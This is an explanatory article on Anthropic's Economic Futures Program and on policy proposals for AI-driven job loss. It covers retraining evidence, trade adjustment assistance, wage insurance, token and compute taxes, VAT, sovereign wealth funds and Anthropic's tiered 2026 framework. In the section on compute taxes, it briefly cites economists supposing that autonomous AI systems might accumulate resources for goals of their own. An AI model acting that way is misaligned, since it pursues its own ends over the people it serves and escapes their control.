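# Anthropic's Economic Futures Program and its proposals for AI's economic transition

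## What is the program, and what help for workers did its 2025 paper survey?

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, runs the Economic Futures Program, which pays outside researchers to study how AI changes the economy and brings them together with policymakers. The program began in June 2025 with small grants, which have since grown into a $200 million research fund. In October 2025 Anthropic published a paper surveying nine groups of policy ideas, mostly other people's, and in June 2026 it issued its own recommendations. The 2025 paper's proposals for workers who lose their jobs look a lot like programs the United States has run for decades, so economists already know something about how well they work.

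### Launch and design

Shortly before the launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. In *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*, Albergotti (2025) linked the program to that warning. He also quoted a skeptic, Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, who said his company had yet to see businesses replacing entry-level workers wholesale.

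Since February 2025, Anthropic had published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude across occupations and places. It presented the new program as an extension of the Index, arguing that publishing data is not enough without discussing what to do. The program's three "pillars" were grants for research, forums for policy proposals, and a larger Index that would track AI use over time.

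Anthropic offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for empirical research, plus $5,000 in Claude credits, and asked recipients to share their findings within six months. It planned 20 to 50 awards, so the first round of grants would total at most $2.5 million. Six months is long enough to analyze existing data but too short to see how a newly retrained worker fares. The program also included two symposia on policy ideas, one at Georgetown University in Washington in September 2025 and one at the London School of Economics that November. Applicants submitted two- or three-page briefs on measures a government or organization could adopt within 18 months.

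Anthropic also formed an Economic Advisory Council of outside economists in April 2025. Verdict listed eight founding members, and *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025) put the number at ten by June. Members advise on research and comment on the company's assessments. The October 2025 paper uses ideas or supporting quotations from four of them, Tyler Cowen, John Horton, Anton Korinek and Ioana Marinescu. That autumn Anthropic committed another $10 million to the program.

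### Nine groups of ideas, three scenarios

Three terms recur throughout the debate. *Displacement* is the loss of a job, or of demand for a kind of work, because AI does it. The *labor share* is the part of national income that workers receive as pay. The rest goes to owners of capital, so if the labor share falls far enough, workers can become poorer even as the economy grows. AI models read and write text in *tokens*, small units that are often a word or part of one, and AI companies usually bill by the token.

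Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorts its nine groups by how severely AI affects the labor market. In the middle scenario, called "moderate", large portions of the workforce see measurable wage declines and job losses. The fast-moving scenario involves dramatic job losses and worsening inequality. Anthropic gave no unemployment rate or other figure to separate the scenarios, though it tried to in its 2026 recommendations.

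| Scenario | Group of ideas | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 1. Workforce training grants | Pay employers who train people on the job |
| Nearly all | 2. Tax incentives for retention and retraining | Treat training as generously as equipment |
| Nearly all | 3. Closing corporate tax loopholes | Tax large partnerships; tax profits where customers are |
| Nearly all | 4. Faster permits for AI infrastructure | Speed approval of data centers, power plants and lines |
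| Moderate | 5. Adjustment assistance for AI displacement | Support and retrain workers who lose jobs to AI |
| Moderate | 6. Taxes on compute or tokens | Tax AI hardware or AI output |
| Fast-moving | 7. Sovereign wealth funds | Hold stakes in AI for the public |
| Fast-moving | 8. Value-added taxes | Tax consumption |
| Fast-moving | 9. New revenue structures | Add, for example, a low-rate tax on business wealth |

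The company wrote that the proposals "don't necessarily represent Anthropic's own policy positions" and called them starting points for research and debate. The exception is permitting reform, which Anthropic said in the same paper it has consistently advocated. It named three sources of delay in the United States: land-use and environmental permits at every level of government; state reviews that can make a new transmission line take ten years or more to build; and approvals to connect a power plant to the grid, which typically take four to six years. One remedy would be for federal agencies to analyze in advance the environmental effects of a whole class of facility, such as data centers, so that each project needs a shorter review.

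Anthropic argued that construction would help workers by bringing local investment and jobs, and that delay would slow productivity. It did not estimate how many jobs there would be or who would get them. Anthropic needs the data centers for its own business, and building them faster would also speed up any displacement that the other ideas are meant to soften. The proposal may well be sound growth policy, but it does little directly for an accountant who has lost their job.

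### Paying employers to train

The training grant comes from American Compass, a conservative think tank. Its executive director, Abigail Ball, presented the idea at the Washington symposium, and her colleague Oren Cass first published a version in 2019, well before the present worry about AI. Cass's white paper for American Compass, *A proposal for funding employer-led noncollege pathways instead of higher education failure*, defines a "trainee" as anyone on a wage below a set threshold who works at least 15 hours a week and spends at least 15 more in a certified training program. The employer would receive $10,000 a year for each trainee, enough to pay $13 an hour for the hours worked, but would still have to provide or buy the training. The money would come from existing subsidies to colleges, which exceed $200 billion a year.

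The proposal draws on an old argument from the economist Gary Becker. A firm that teaches a worker generally useful skills may lose the worker to a competitor or have to pay more to keep them, so firms teach too little. Cass adds that the public wants workers to gain skills they can take elsewhere for higher pay, but firms have the least reason to fund that training. The proposal's weakness is that the government would also pay for training that firms would have provided anyway. Cass accepts some misuse in exchange for a simple program, while American Compass' *Workforce Training Grant*, a shorter version of the proposal, would have the Labor Department certify programs and drop those that underperform.

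A smaller federal scheme already exists. The Department of Labor awarded more than $86 million to 14 states in September 2025 to reimburse part of employers' training costs, according to its *Industry-Driven Skills Training Fund Grant Summaries*. At Cass's rate, that would cover about 8,600 trainees for a year.

Cass rests much of his case on the poor record of government training. The best evidence he cites is a randomized trial in which the Labor Department's evaluators assigned participants in 28 local areas to basic services such as workshops, to more intensive help with job search, or to intensive help plus training, and followed them for about two and a half years. People eligible for training at first earned less than those who received only intensive help, because some were in class, and later earned about the same. Fewer than half of those who trained for a particular occupation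 found a job in it. But eligibility did not make people much more likely to train, so the trial is a better test of *offering* training than of the training itself.

A newer study covers far more people but has a weaker design. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) analyzed about 23 million records from the main federal workforce program between 2017 and 2023. They scored each participant from −1 to 1, based equally on the change in wages and whether the person had moved to less routine work. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change. About 45 percent of participants returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. Only about 5 percent received any training. The score requires a wage after leaving the program, so it excludes people who left for unemployment, and the true result is probably worse.

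Employer-led programs did best, especially apprenticeships, though these made up just 2 percent of the program's training in 2023–24. This result is encouraging and fits Cass's argument, but it could also arise because employers pick the most promising people and because apprentices, unlike people in classrooms, have a job from the first day. Jacobs and Canedy warn that those who train are a highly self-selected group. The employer-led model seems the better choice, but their data don't show how much of its advantage would remain if the government paid for it on a large scale.

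### A course and a server in the tax code

The second idea would change what training costs a firm after tax. Sharfuddin (2025), in *A Proactive Response to AI-Driven Job Displacement*, a brief for the market-oriented Mercatus Center, argues that US tax law favors investment in machines over training. Since July 2025, a firm can deduct the full price of a robot or an AI server in the year it buys it. It can deduct a worker's education only if the course maintains or improves skills for the present job or the firm requires it. Even then, it can't deduct a course that qualifies the worker for a new trade, which is the training a worker may need when the old trade is disappearing.

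Suppose an employer with a written educational assistance plan pays $10,000 for a course that prepares a bookkeeper to become an electrician. The first $5,250 is tax-free for the worker, and the remaining $4,750 counts as pay. A worker in the 22 percent income tax bracket would owe $1,045 in income tax and about $363 in payroll tax on that amount, even though the money went to the course. The employer would owe another $363 in payroll tax. BDO's *IRS Updates FAQ on Section 127 Educational Assistance Programs* notes that amounts above the cap can be tax-free under another exclusion, such as the one for "working condition" benefits. That exclusion covers training for the job a worker already holds, so it would not help the bookkeeper.

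The $5,250 cap dates from 1986, and Sharfuddin calculates that it would be about $15,500 if it had kept up with prices. Congress has since tied the cap to the cost of living. The IRS (2026) confirmed that it stays at $5,250 for 2025 and 2026 and rises with the cost of living after that, but these increases won't make up for the value it has lost since 1986.

Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors simpler taxes, agrees with Sharfuddin that the present rules discourage firms from training people for new jobs. In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel responds to a different claim, that the tax code favors capital. He points out that wages are fully deductible in the year a firm pays them, and that the main remaining asymmetry is the employer's payroll tax. The bookkeeper's employer can likewise normally deduct the extra $4,750 if it reports the money as pay. The penalty in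 the example is therefore about $1,770 for the employer and bookkeeper combined, or 18 percent of the price of the course. That is a real cost, but much smaller than the contrast between a deductible robot and a non-deductible course suggests.

It is less clear whether firms would train more if the penalty went away. In her notes, Sharfuddin cites a study by Edwin Leuven and Hessel Oosterbeek of an extra tax deduction for training workers aged 40 or older. Training rose by 15 to 20 percent at age 40, but largely because firms changed when or whom they trained. The reform also works only if an employer is willing to pay. A firm might pay to retrain the bookkeeper for another job it needs to fill, but a firm closing its accounts department has little reason to train an electrician for another employer.

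### Adjustment assistance

For displaced workers, the October 2025 paper describes Automation Adjustment Assistance, a proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning. They would start the program at about $700 million a year and expand or shrink it with the pace of displacement. In an earlier brief, *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* (2025), Manning suggested directing help to workers in high-risk occupations and modeling the program partly on Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962 for workers who lose their jobs to imports. The proposed starting budget is close to that of the account that funds TAA, which was about $740 million in both 2018 and 2019, according to the Department of Labor.

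Economists disagree about whether TAA helped the people it reached. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft, 2026) reviews the evaluations. In 2012 the research firm Mathematica compared participants with unemployed workers outside the program. After four years the participants had nearly caught up in employment and earnings, but they had not made up for the time spent in training, and Mathematica estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant. The economist Benjamin Hyman reached the opposite conclusion in 2018. Some government investigators approve far more petitions than others in the same industry, so who got help depended partly on luck, and Hyman used this to measure the program's effect. He found that workers who retrained through TAA gave up roughly $10,000 in income while enrolled and then earned about $50,000 more over ten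 years.

Hyman's design deserves more weight than Mathematica's. Mathematica's comparison group may have differed from TAA participants in unrecorded ways, and its four-year follow-up included the Great Recession and captured most of the cost of training but only some of the return. Still, Hyman's result describes workers whose petitions could have been either approved or denied, and the gains faded in states with short training.

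The evidence on wage insurance is more encouraging. This temporary payment replaces part of the pay a displaced worker loses by taking a lower-paid job. TAA set an age limit of 50 for it, offering it only to older workers, so Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, could compare people on either side of the limit. According to Leibenluft, eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percent over the first two years and increased earnings by $18,000 over four years, and the program returned more to the government than it cost.

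TAA's worst failure was that it reached too few workers. In its first six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications they received, largely because workers had to show that imports under trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. The rules later loosened, but coverage stayed low. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, while TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. The program lapsed in 2022. A bill to revive it, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026), was before the House in March 2026.

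An AI version would have more trouble establishing why jobs were lost. Trade statistics can show a surge of imports before a factory closes, but a firm that hires four junior analysts where it once hired ten may not be able to tell how much AI had to do with it. Making everyone in a listed occupation eligible would avoid the problem, at the risk of listing the wrong occupations. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for strengthening unemployment insurance instead, since it pays whatever the cause. Funding is also a problem. Spread over 2 million displaced workers, $700 million comes to $350 each, so how much the program could help would depend largely on whether Congress let the budget grow in time.

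### When many occupations shrink at once

Most of this evidence concerns people who lost a job while most other kinds of work continued, which may not be the case with AI. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) considers the possibility that AI becomes a general substitute for human labor. The most common outcome in the records Jacobs and Canedy studied was a return to the old industry, which doesn't help if that industry is the one cutting staff. The TAA workers Hyman studied did well partly because they switched industries and moved to places with better prospects, which requires other industries and places to be hiring. And if the number of openings is fixed, training one applicant mostly moves that person ahead of another.

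It is also hard to know what to train people for. Jacobs and Canedy count a move into less routine work as a success because earlier computers took over routine work, but they acknowledge that the same move can leave a worker more exposed to AI. An apprenticeship at least teaches a skill that an employer wants today, but demand for that skill may end before the training does. Speakers at a conference that Stanford University (2026) reported on in March thought existing training systems were too slow and too cut off from employers to handle years of sustained job churn. Wage insurance doesn't require guessing which skills will last, but it too pays only workers who have found another job.

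## How would taxes on AI, a value-added tax and public wealth funds work?

Governments need money for adjustment assistance, and they raise much of their revenue by taxing wages. Suppose, for illustration, that a country taxes labor income at 25 percent and capital income at 10 percent, and workers receive $60 of every $100 the economy earns. The government collects $15 from labor and $4 from capital, or $19. If the labor share falls to 45 percent, it collects $11.25 and $5.50, or $16.75, about 12 percent less. The fall from 60 to 45 percent is the extreme case that Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, described at Harvard in September 2026, according to a Chinese-language report of the event, Zhao's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (2026).

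This calculation assumes that total income stays fixed. If AI made the economy more than about 13 percent larger, the government would collect more dollars than before, even at the lower labor share. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has raised the possibility of such a windfall, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. But the cost of supporting people without work might grow too. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) work through scenarios that combine faster growth with more inequality, job displacement and a higher capital share. Since nobody knows which scenario will occur, they look for policies that would work in several of them.

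### Tokens first, hardware later

The October 2025 paper drew its proposed AI taxes from Korinek and Lockwood, two economists at the University of Virginia. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), they argue that what a government should tax changes as AI takes over more of the work.

They begin with the limits of taxing wages. Let *a* be the share of income that goes to capital and *e* measure how strongly people cut their work when their take-home pay falls. Whatever the rate, a labor tax can raise at most (1 − *a*) / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*)) as a share of output. If *e* is 0.5, the maximum is 46 percent of output when labor's share of income is 60 percent, 37 percent when it is 45 percent, and under 10 percent when it is 10 percent.

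The obvious replacement is a tax on capital, and its effect depends on which of two kinds of capital income Korinek and Lockwood distinguish is taxed. The *normal return* is the minimum investors need to invest, so taxing it leaves the economy with less capital. *Rents* are returns above that minimum, such as monopoly profits, and a government could tax them heavily without discouraging investment if it could identify them. A consumption tax does not discourage saving, because a dollar is taxed at the same rate whether its owner spends it now or later. People who live off capital also pay it. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth. For example, a 25 percent tax on purchases has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages and existing wealth.

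A token tax, meaning a tax on AI output sold to users, fits this plan if only final consumers pay it. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday would pay, while an airline using the same model to schedule its crews would not. A compute tax falls on the chips and other hardware that AI runs on. That hardware is capital, so the tax would discourage people from building it and would conflict with Anthropic's aim of faster data center permits. Korinek and Lockwood would consider a compute tax at this stage only if something prevented the government from taxing consumption enough.

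Korinek and Lockwood view compute taxes differently if AI systems come to absorb much of the economy's output. This could happen if a few owners with more money than they can spend keep reinvesting it, or if autonomous systems accumulate resources for goals of their own. Human spending would then be a shrinking part of the economy, and a consumption tax would miss the rest. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing AI capital to harvesting a growing tree, since cutting more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 percent of the AI's capital each year. With faster growth and different assumptions about how people trade present against future consumption, it rises to about 11 percent. Both figures come from a model in which a single AI entity owns all the capital, so they offer little guidance for setting a tax on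 data centers today.

### A tax to slow automation

McCrory made a different case for a token tax. He was speaking at a September 23 forum moderated by the economist Jason Furman, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). In Zhao's account, McCrory likened the tax to one on carbon or tobacco, meant to discourage excessive adoption. A firm that replaces an employee with AI saves the salary, but the employee loses income, and the public pays more in benefits and collects less in tax. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an *externality*, and a corrective tax makes whoever causes the cost pay for it. 华尔街见闻's short summary, *Anthropic首席经济学家：AI或让劳动收入占比暴跌*, adds that McCrory thought people had trouble coping financially with a spell of unemployment, and that he wanted more research on the tax.

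Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas make a related argument in "The AI Layoff Trap", which Santens (2026) discusses in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All*. Laid-off workers buy less, but the firm that dismissed them loses only a little of that spending, and its competitors lose the rest. Each firm therefore keeps automating even if all of them would do better by slowing down, so Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation.

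These arguments lead to opposite designs. If the purpose is revenue, Korinek and Lockwood would exempt businesses, but a tax meant to prevent layoffs has to fall on businesses, because they make the layoffs. A corrective tax that works also raises less money, because firms automate less, so legislators overpromise if they say it will both slow automation and pay for a large new program.

The comparison with carbon also has a weakness. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, but the effect of a million tokens depends on how they are used. They might replace a claims clerk or help a nurse diagnose more patients. In his Bank of England lecture, *Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek advised governments to aim corrective taxes as directly as possible at the harm, which a flat charge on tokens does not do well. McCrory told the Harvard audience that AI seems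 so far to complement skilled workers, which suggests that much of a token tax today would fall on uses that put nobody out of work. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* goes further and rejects the comparison with harmful goods because computing is not a vice.

Still, an imperfect tax can be better than none. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz find that when redistribution is costly, a government should also steer technology away from uses that hurt low earners. But they find that steering becomes less effective as labor's role in the economy declines. The case for a corrective tax is therefore strongest while most people still have jobs, and weaker once there is little work left, which is the situation Korinek and Lockwood designed their consumption taxes for.

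Raghuram Rajan offers a more modest reason for taxing AI in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026). He wants to offset the payroll tax, which employers owe on wages but not on AI. He would start with a low token tax and raise it with experience. He also suggests a tax credit for training. Firms could use a third of it for each year the worker stays employed, perhaps only against their token tax. His case doesn't depend on forecasts of mass unemployment, and it gives at least a rough guide to the rate. The employer's side of US payroll tax is 7.65 percent on most wages, well above the token tax rate that Anthropic's chief executive has suggested.

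### What the tax would raise

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that perhaps 3 percent of the revenue from using AI models could go to the government. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Three percent of that would be $3 billion a year.

That $3 billion would pay for the $700 million adjustment assistance program four times over, but it would not come close to funding a basic income. Giving 260 million adults $1,000 a month would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, and $3 billion split among them is less than $12 each. For a 3 percent tax to cover the full cost, taxable AI sales would have to reach $104 trillion, more than three times the size of the American economy. Even $3 billion is a high estimate, because it counts sales to businesses and to customers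 abroad. A US tax on final consumers only, as Korinek and Lockwood recommend, would raise less.

Amodei has since mentioned larger sources of revenue. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* that he spoke of paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic's 2026 recommendations would turn to new tax bases only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

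Some politicians want to tax AI now. Representative Greg Casar proposed taxing AI to fund a mass employment program in The American Prospect's *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026). The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026) noted an op-ed by Senator Elizabeth Warren and a Senate candidate's plan that includes a token tax. Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank wary of the trend, listed Andrew Yang, Bill Gates and the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson among the supporters of some tax on AI or robots. Most of these proposals are still op-eds and campaign plans that don't settle what to tax or whom to exempt.

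### Why economists hesitate

The best-known objection comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, who concluded in 1971 that governments should generally leave the inputs of production untaxed. Suppose a law firm can have documents reviewed by AI for $100 or by paralegals for $102. A 3 percent token tax raises the price of the AI review to $103, so the firm hires the paralegals. The government collects nothing, and the review uses $2 more in resources than necessary. Exempting businesses solves the problem, but officials would then have to separate business use from private use when a freelancer has one subscription for both. A supporter of the corrective tax would reply that the $2 is worth paying if it prevents a larger loss to the paralegals. That may be true for some jobs, but nobody has measured the loss well enough to set a rate.

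Users could also avoid the tax by buying tokens from a foreign provider or generating their own with an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Rajan concedes that payments to foreign providers are harder to track but thinks the problem can be solved. Governments already collect sales taxes from foreign sellers of digital services. Models that companies run themselves are harder to tax. A government could tax rented computing power or require large firms to report their own use, but the closer it gets to taxing the machines, the more the token tax becomes a compute tax.

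It also matters whether AI use is taxed per token or as a percentage of the price. According to ranbeer's personal blog *Taxing the machine*, the investor Mark Cuban has suggested a charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens, and the market handled about 1.5 quadrillion tokens a month in late 2025. If that rough volume is right, the charge would raise up to $9 billion a year. But a fixed charge is a higher tax rate on cheaper models, and the rate rises as prices fall. Fifty cents is a 5 percent tax on a model priced at $10 per million tokens, 50 percent at $1 and 500 percent at 10 cents. Developers could also reduce the tax they owe by redesigning tokens so that each holds more text. A percentage of the price avoids both problems, but its revenue falls with prices unless people buy enough extra AI to make up for it. The percentage still seems clearly better for raising money.

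Finally, it isn't clear who would bear the cost. Economists call this *tax incidence*, and it doesn't depend on who sends the money to the government. Anthropic wrote that AI taxes would directly affect its revenue and profitability. But if competition has pushed prices close to cost, AI companies will pass most of the tax on to customers, who may pass it on to their own customers or pay their staff less. A company with few rivals and high profit margins might absorb more. Experience with other taxes offers some guidance, but AI prices and competition change quickly. Anthropic's fund now invites research on incidence, among other questions.

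### How a value-added tax works

A value-added tax (VAT) is a tax on consumption that businesses collect in stages. Each seller charges the tax, subtracts whatever VAT it paid to its own suppliers, and sends the difference to the government. Here is a table sold in a country with a 10 percent VAT:

| Seller | Price before tax | VAT charged | Credit for VAT paid | Sent to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
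| Sawmill | $100 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Carpenter | $250 | $25 | $10 | $15 |
| Shop | $400 | $40 | $25 | $15 |

The government receives $40, or 10 percent of the final price, and no business bears the tax on its inputs. If the carpenter also pays for an AI design tool, the carpenter gets a credit for the VAT on it. VAT is therefore a ready-made way to tax AI used by consumers but not by firms, and Korinek and Lockwood would collect token taxes this way. By Anthropic's count, every member of the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, has a VAT except the United States. In Europe, where VAT already applies to chatbot subscriptions, a token tax on consumers would be an extra tax on a single product. Korinek and Lockwood think such special rates could become worthwhile once labor matters less, but they accept the prevailing view that mostly uniform rates are best today.

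John Horton, the MIT economist on Anthropic's council, called value-added taxes "non-distortionary and to an extent, self-enforcing". The claim about self-enforcement is fair, because each business wants an invoice from its supplier to claim credit for the tax it paid, and that invoice gives the government a record of the supplier's sale. Consumers have no credit to claim, so cheating is still possible on retail sales.

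Horton's description of a VAT as "non-distortionary" is too strong. A uniform VAT with a steady rate doesn't push firms toward one input over another or people toward spending now over saving, but it reduces what a day's work can buy. With a 25 percent VAT, $100 of wages buys $80 of goods, the same as under a 20 percent income tax, so both taxes give people the same reason to work less. A VAT also favors things people do for themselves. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of washing dishes by hand, which takes untaxed time, instead of buying a dishwasher. Horton's description fits better in the future the October 2025 paper warns about, since a tax can't discourage much work if little work is available.

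The burden on the poor is a more practical concern. Under a 10 percent VAT that applies to everything, a household that spends its whole income of $30,000 pays about $2,700 of it in tax, or 9 percent. A household that earns $300,000 and spends $165,000 pays $15,000, or 5 percent. The gap is smaller over a lifetime, because the richer household or its heirs will probably spend some of the savings later, but that doesn't help a family that is short of money now. Many countries charge less on food, which helps the poor but also cuts the tax on everyone else's groceries. A flat rebate helps the poor more for the same money. If each household received $3,000 a year, the poorer one would get about $270 more than it paid in VAT, and the richer one would still pay $12,000 after the rebate. Korinek and Lockwood include an equal payment to everyone in their model for this reason.

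The United States might be closer to taxing consumption than its lack of a VAT suggests. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, compares the present to the introduction of modern income taxes. Yet Korinek and Lockwood, who thank him for the point, note that an income tax that exempts retirement savings already works partly like a consumption tax. By their rough calculation, replacing all American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent. A sudden rise in consumption taxes would also affect retirees who had already paid income tax on the money they saved and would pay tax again when they spent it.

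### Taxing corporate profits and wealth

David Gamage, a tax policy expert, would fix business taxes before AI strains them further. He would start with what Anthropic calls the partnership gap. An ordinary corporation pays tax on its profits, but a partnership generally doesn't, and its partners pay instead. Gamage would tax large partnerships as businesses too.

His other fix deals with companies that move profits to low-tax places on paper. This is easy when the main asset is software or an AI model, because the company can assign the rights to a foreign subsidiary and pay it for their use. Gamage would have states treat the parent and its subsidiaries as one business and tax a share of the total profit based on where the customers are. If a group earned $1 billion worldwide and made 8 percent of its sales in a state, the state would apply its tax to $80 million of the profit, wherever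 the group had booked it. The method needs a rule for locating customers, which is hard to write when a firm buys AI access at its head office for staff in 30 states. But moving customers is much harder than moving a patent, and this looks like a sensible reform whatever AI does to jobs.

Gamage's low-rate business wealth tax is more ambitious. He argues that accountants can reduce reported profits and that assessors struggle to value assets, so tax is harder to avoid when a business owes both an income tax and a wealth tax. He compares the wealth tax to an investment manager's annual fee and the income tax to the manager's share of the gains. An AI company worth $10 billion that reports no profit because it spends everything on expansion would owe no income tax, but a wealth tax of 0.2 percent, a rate chosen here for illustration, would raise $20 million.

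A company may have no profit to pay a wealth tax with, and the tax also falls on the normal return, which Korinek and Lockwood would rather leave alone. For a firm whose assets return 5 percent a year, a tax of 0.2 percent of their value takes 4 percent of the return. If assessors value the assets at cost, a near-monopoly earning 20 percent loses only 1 percent of its return, so the tax is lightest on the firms with the largest rents. Using market value would correct this, but private companies don't have a daily share price. The proposal works better as a backstop against avoidance, which is how Gamage presents it, than as a main source of revenue.

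### Owning a share instead

A *sovereign wealth fund* is a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public. The October 2025 paper suggests that such funds could buy stakes in AI, so that the public gains if AI companies capture an outsized share of wealth. Korinek and Lockwood like the idea as insurance, because the fund's shares would probably rise in value if AI made labor worth less and wage tax revenue shrank. If AI stalls, the fund earns little, but wage taxes keep coming in.

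How well this works depends on the price the government pays. Suppose it borrows $100 billion at 4 percent and buys AI shares at the market price. If the shares return 10 percent, the government earns $6 billion a year after interest, or about $23 for each of 260 million adults. If they lose half their value, taxpayers owe $50 billion more than the fund is worth. The market price already includes what investors expect AI to earn, so the shares are a bargain only if AI earns more than that. An AI crash could also reduce tax receipts at the same time, which would weaken the fund as insurance. Paying every adult $1,000 a month from a 10 percent return would take a much larger fund, with about $31 trillion in assets.

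A government could instead require AI companies to give it new shares for free. Existing owners would bear the cost, as with a one-time tax on wealth. In Korinek and Lockwood's theory, such a tax is desirable if nobody expects it, but they consider it impractical because investors would see it as expropriation and fear a second round. Ownership also creates a conflict of interest, because a government that pays its citizens from AI profits has a reason to regulate AI companies less strictly. Anthropic, however, counts the chance to shape the industry's behavior as an advantage of ownership.

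Emma Casey, Emma Rockall and Helena Roy proposed a British version, the AI Bond, for the think tank Centre for British Progress. They want Britain to invest enough in the "AI stack", the chain of technologies behind AI, and to spread the returns across the country, even if the research jobs cluster in cities like London. Calling it a bond doesn't settle who would take the profits and losses. An ordinary government bond pays fixed interest, so taxpayers, through the Treasury, would keep any extra profit and cover any loss. If payments rose and fell with the investments, bondholders would share the profits and losses, but people without savings couldn't buy in. To reach them, the government would have to take the risk itself and pay the profits out to everyone.

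## What does Anthropic itself recommend, and at what level of unemployment?

In June 2026 Anthropic, which had been collecting other people's ideas, made its own recommendations in the Economic Policy Framework for the United States (Anthropic, 2026). The framework ties each set of measures to a rate of unemployment. The company says it wants to give workers, firms and governments more time to adapt. Brookings, a Washington think tank, called Anthropic the first leading AI developer to publish an economic policy framework.

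| Tier | Unemployment | Lead measure | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for more people | Wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for keeping staff, easier licensing, job matching |
| 2 | About 10% | Unemployment insurance that extends automatically | Help for hard-hit industries, payments after benefits run out, rules to slow displacement |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support | New taxes, basic income or public stakes in AI, more public spending on care and teaching |

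Anthropic recommends some preparations in every tier. It wants statistical agencies to track how heavily firms use AI, and it wants AI companies, including itself, to be required to report how customers use their models and what happens to workers. It also proposes a small government unit to monitor AI in each sector of the economy and warn when a response is needed.

Anthropic also wants states to modernize the systems that pay unemployment insurance. During the pandemic, many states ran old software that couldn't handle the volume of claims, took months to add emergency benefits and paid out billions of dollars improperly. Modernization is the least controversial part of the framework and perhaps the most urgent, since the automatic extensions in Tier 2 would achieve little in a state that can't process claims.

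### Shares before layoffs

The lead measure in Tier 1 is the pre-distributive capital account, an investment account that a person receives before any job loss. The federal government already seeds such accounts for newborns, called Trump Accounts. Anthropic would open them to young adults entering work and to workers in occupations exposed to AI, and eventually to every working-age adult. Holders could withdraw money to retrain, move or earn a credential.

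The accounts can currently hold only index funds, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of its proposals. Anthropic would let them hold shares in AI companies too. Index funds already include AI companies listed on the stock market, so the change matters most for private ones, which Anthropic was when it made the proposal. Windfall Trust pointed out that Anthropic had not promised to give the public any of its own shares, and thought doing so at a stock market listing would show how serious the company was.

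Anthropic doesn't say how much the government should deposit. At a return of 7 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,230 in three years and $3,870 in twenty, so an account opened now would do little for someone who loses a job in 2029. Anthropic concedes this and gives it as the reason to start early. A worker who withdraws the money for retraining also has less left if Tier 3 arrives.

The other Tier 1 measures mostly try to keep people in work. About 24 percent of American workers hold a license or certification, and Anthropic would pay states to recognize licenses from elsewhere or shorten the process of getting one. Companies that adopt AI could earn tax credits over several years for moving staff into substantially different roles. Anthropic admits that these credits can prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud. Windfall Trust adds that the credits protect people who already have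 jobs, whereas the first sign of trouble may be that firms stop hiring new workers.

### Wage insurance in three countries

Anthropic cites encouraging American evidence on wage insurance and less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. In the American study, Hyman and colleagues followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms that had sought trade assistance. Workers aged 50 or over could skip retraining and receive up to half the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years. Disability insurance rules also change at 50, so the researchers subtracted any jump at that age among workers whose petitions the government had denied.

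The early employment gain of 8 to 17 percentage points faded to zero by the fourth year. The $18,000 earnings gain is large next to the $68,630 that workers just under the age limit earned over four years, and it came mainly from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers were no more likely to change industries, although some supporters had hoped they would be. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and retraining may have similar long-run effects.

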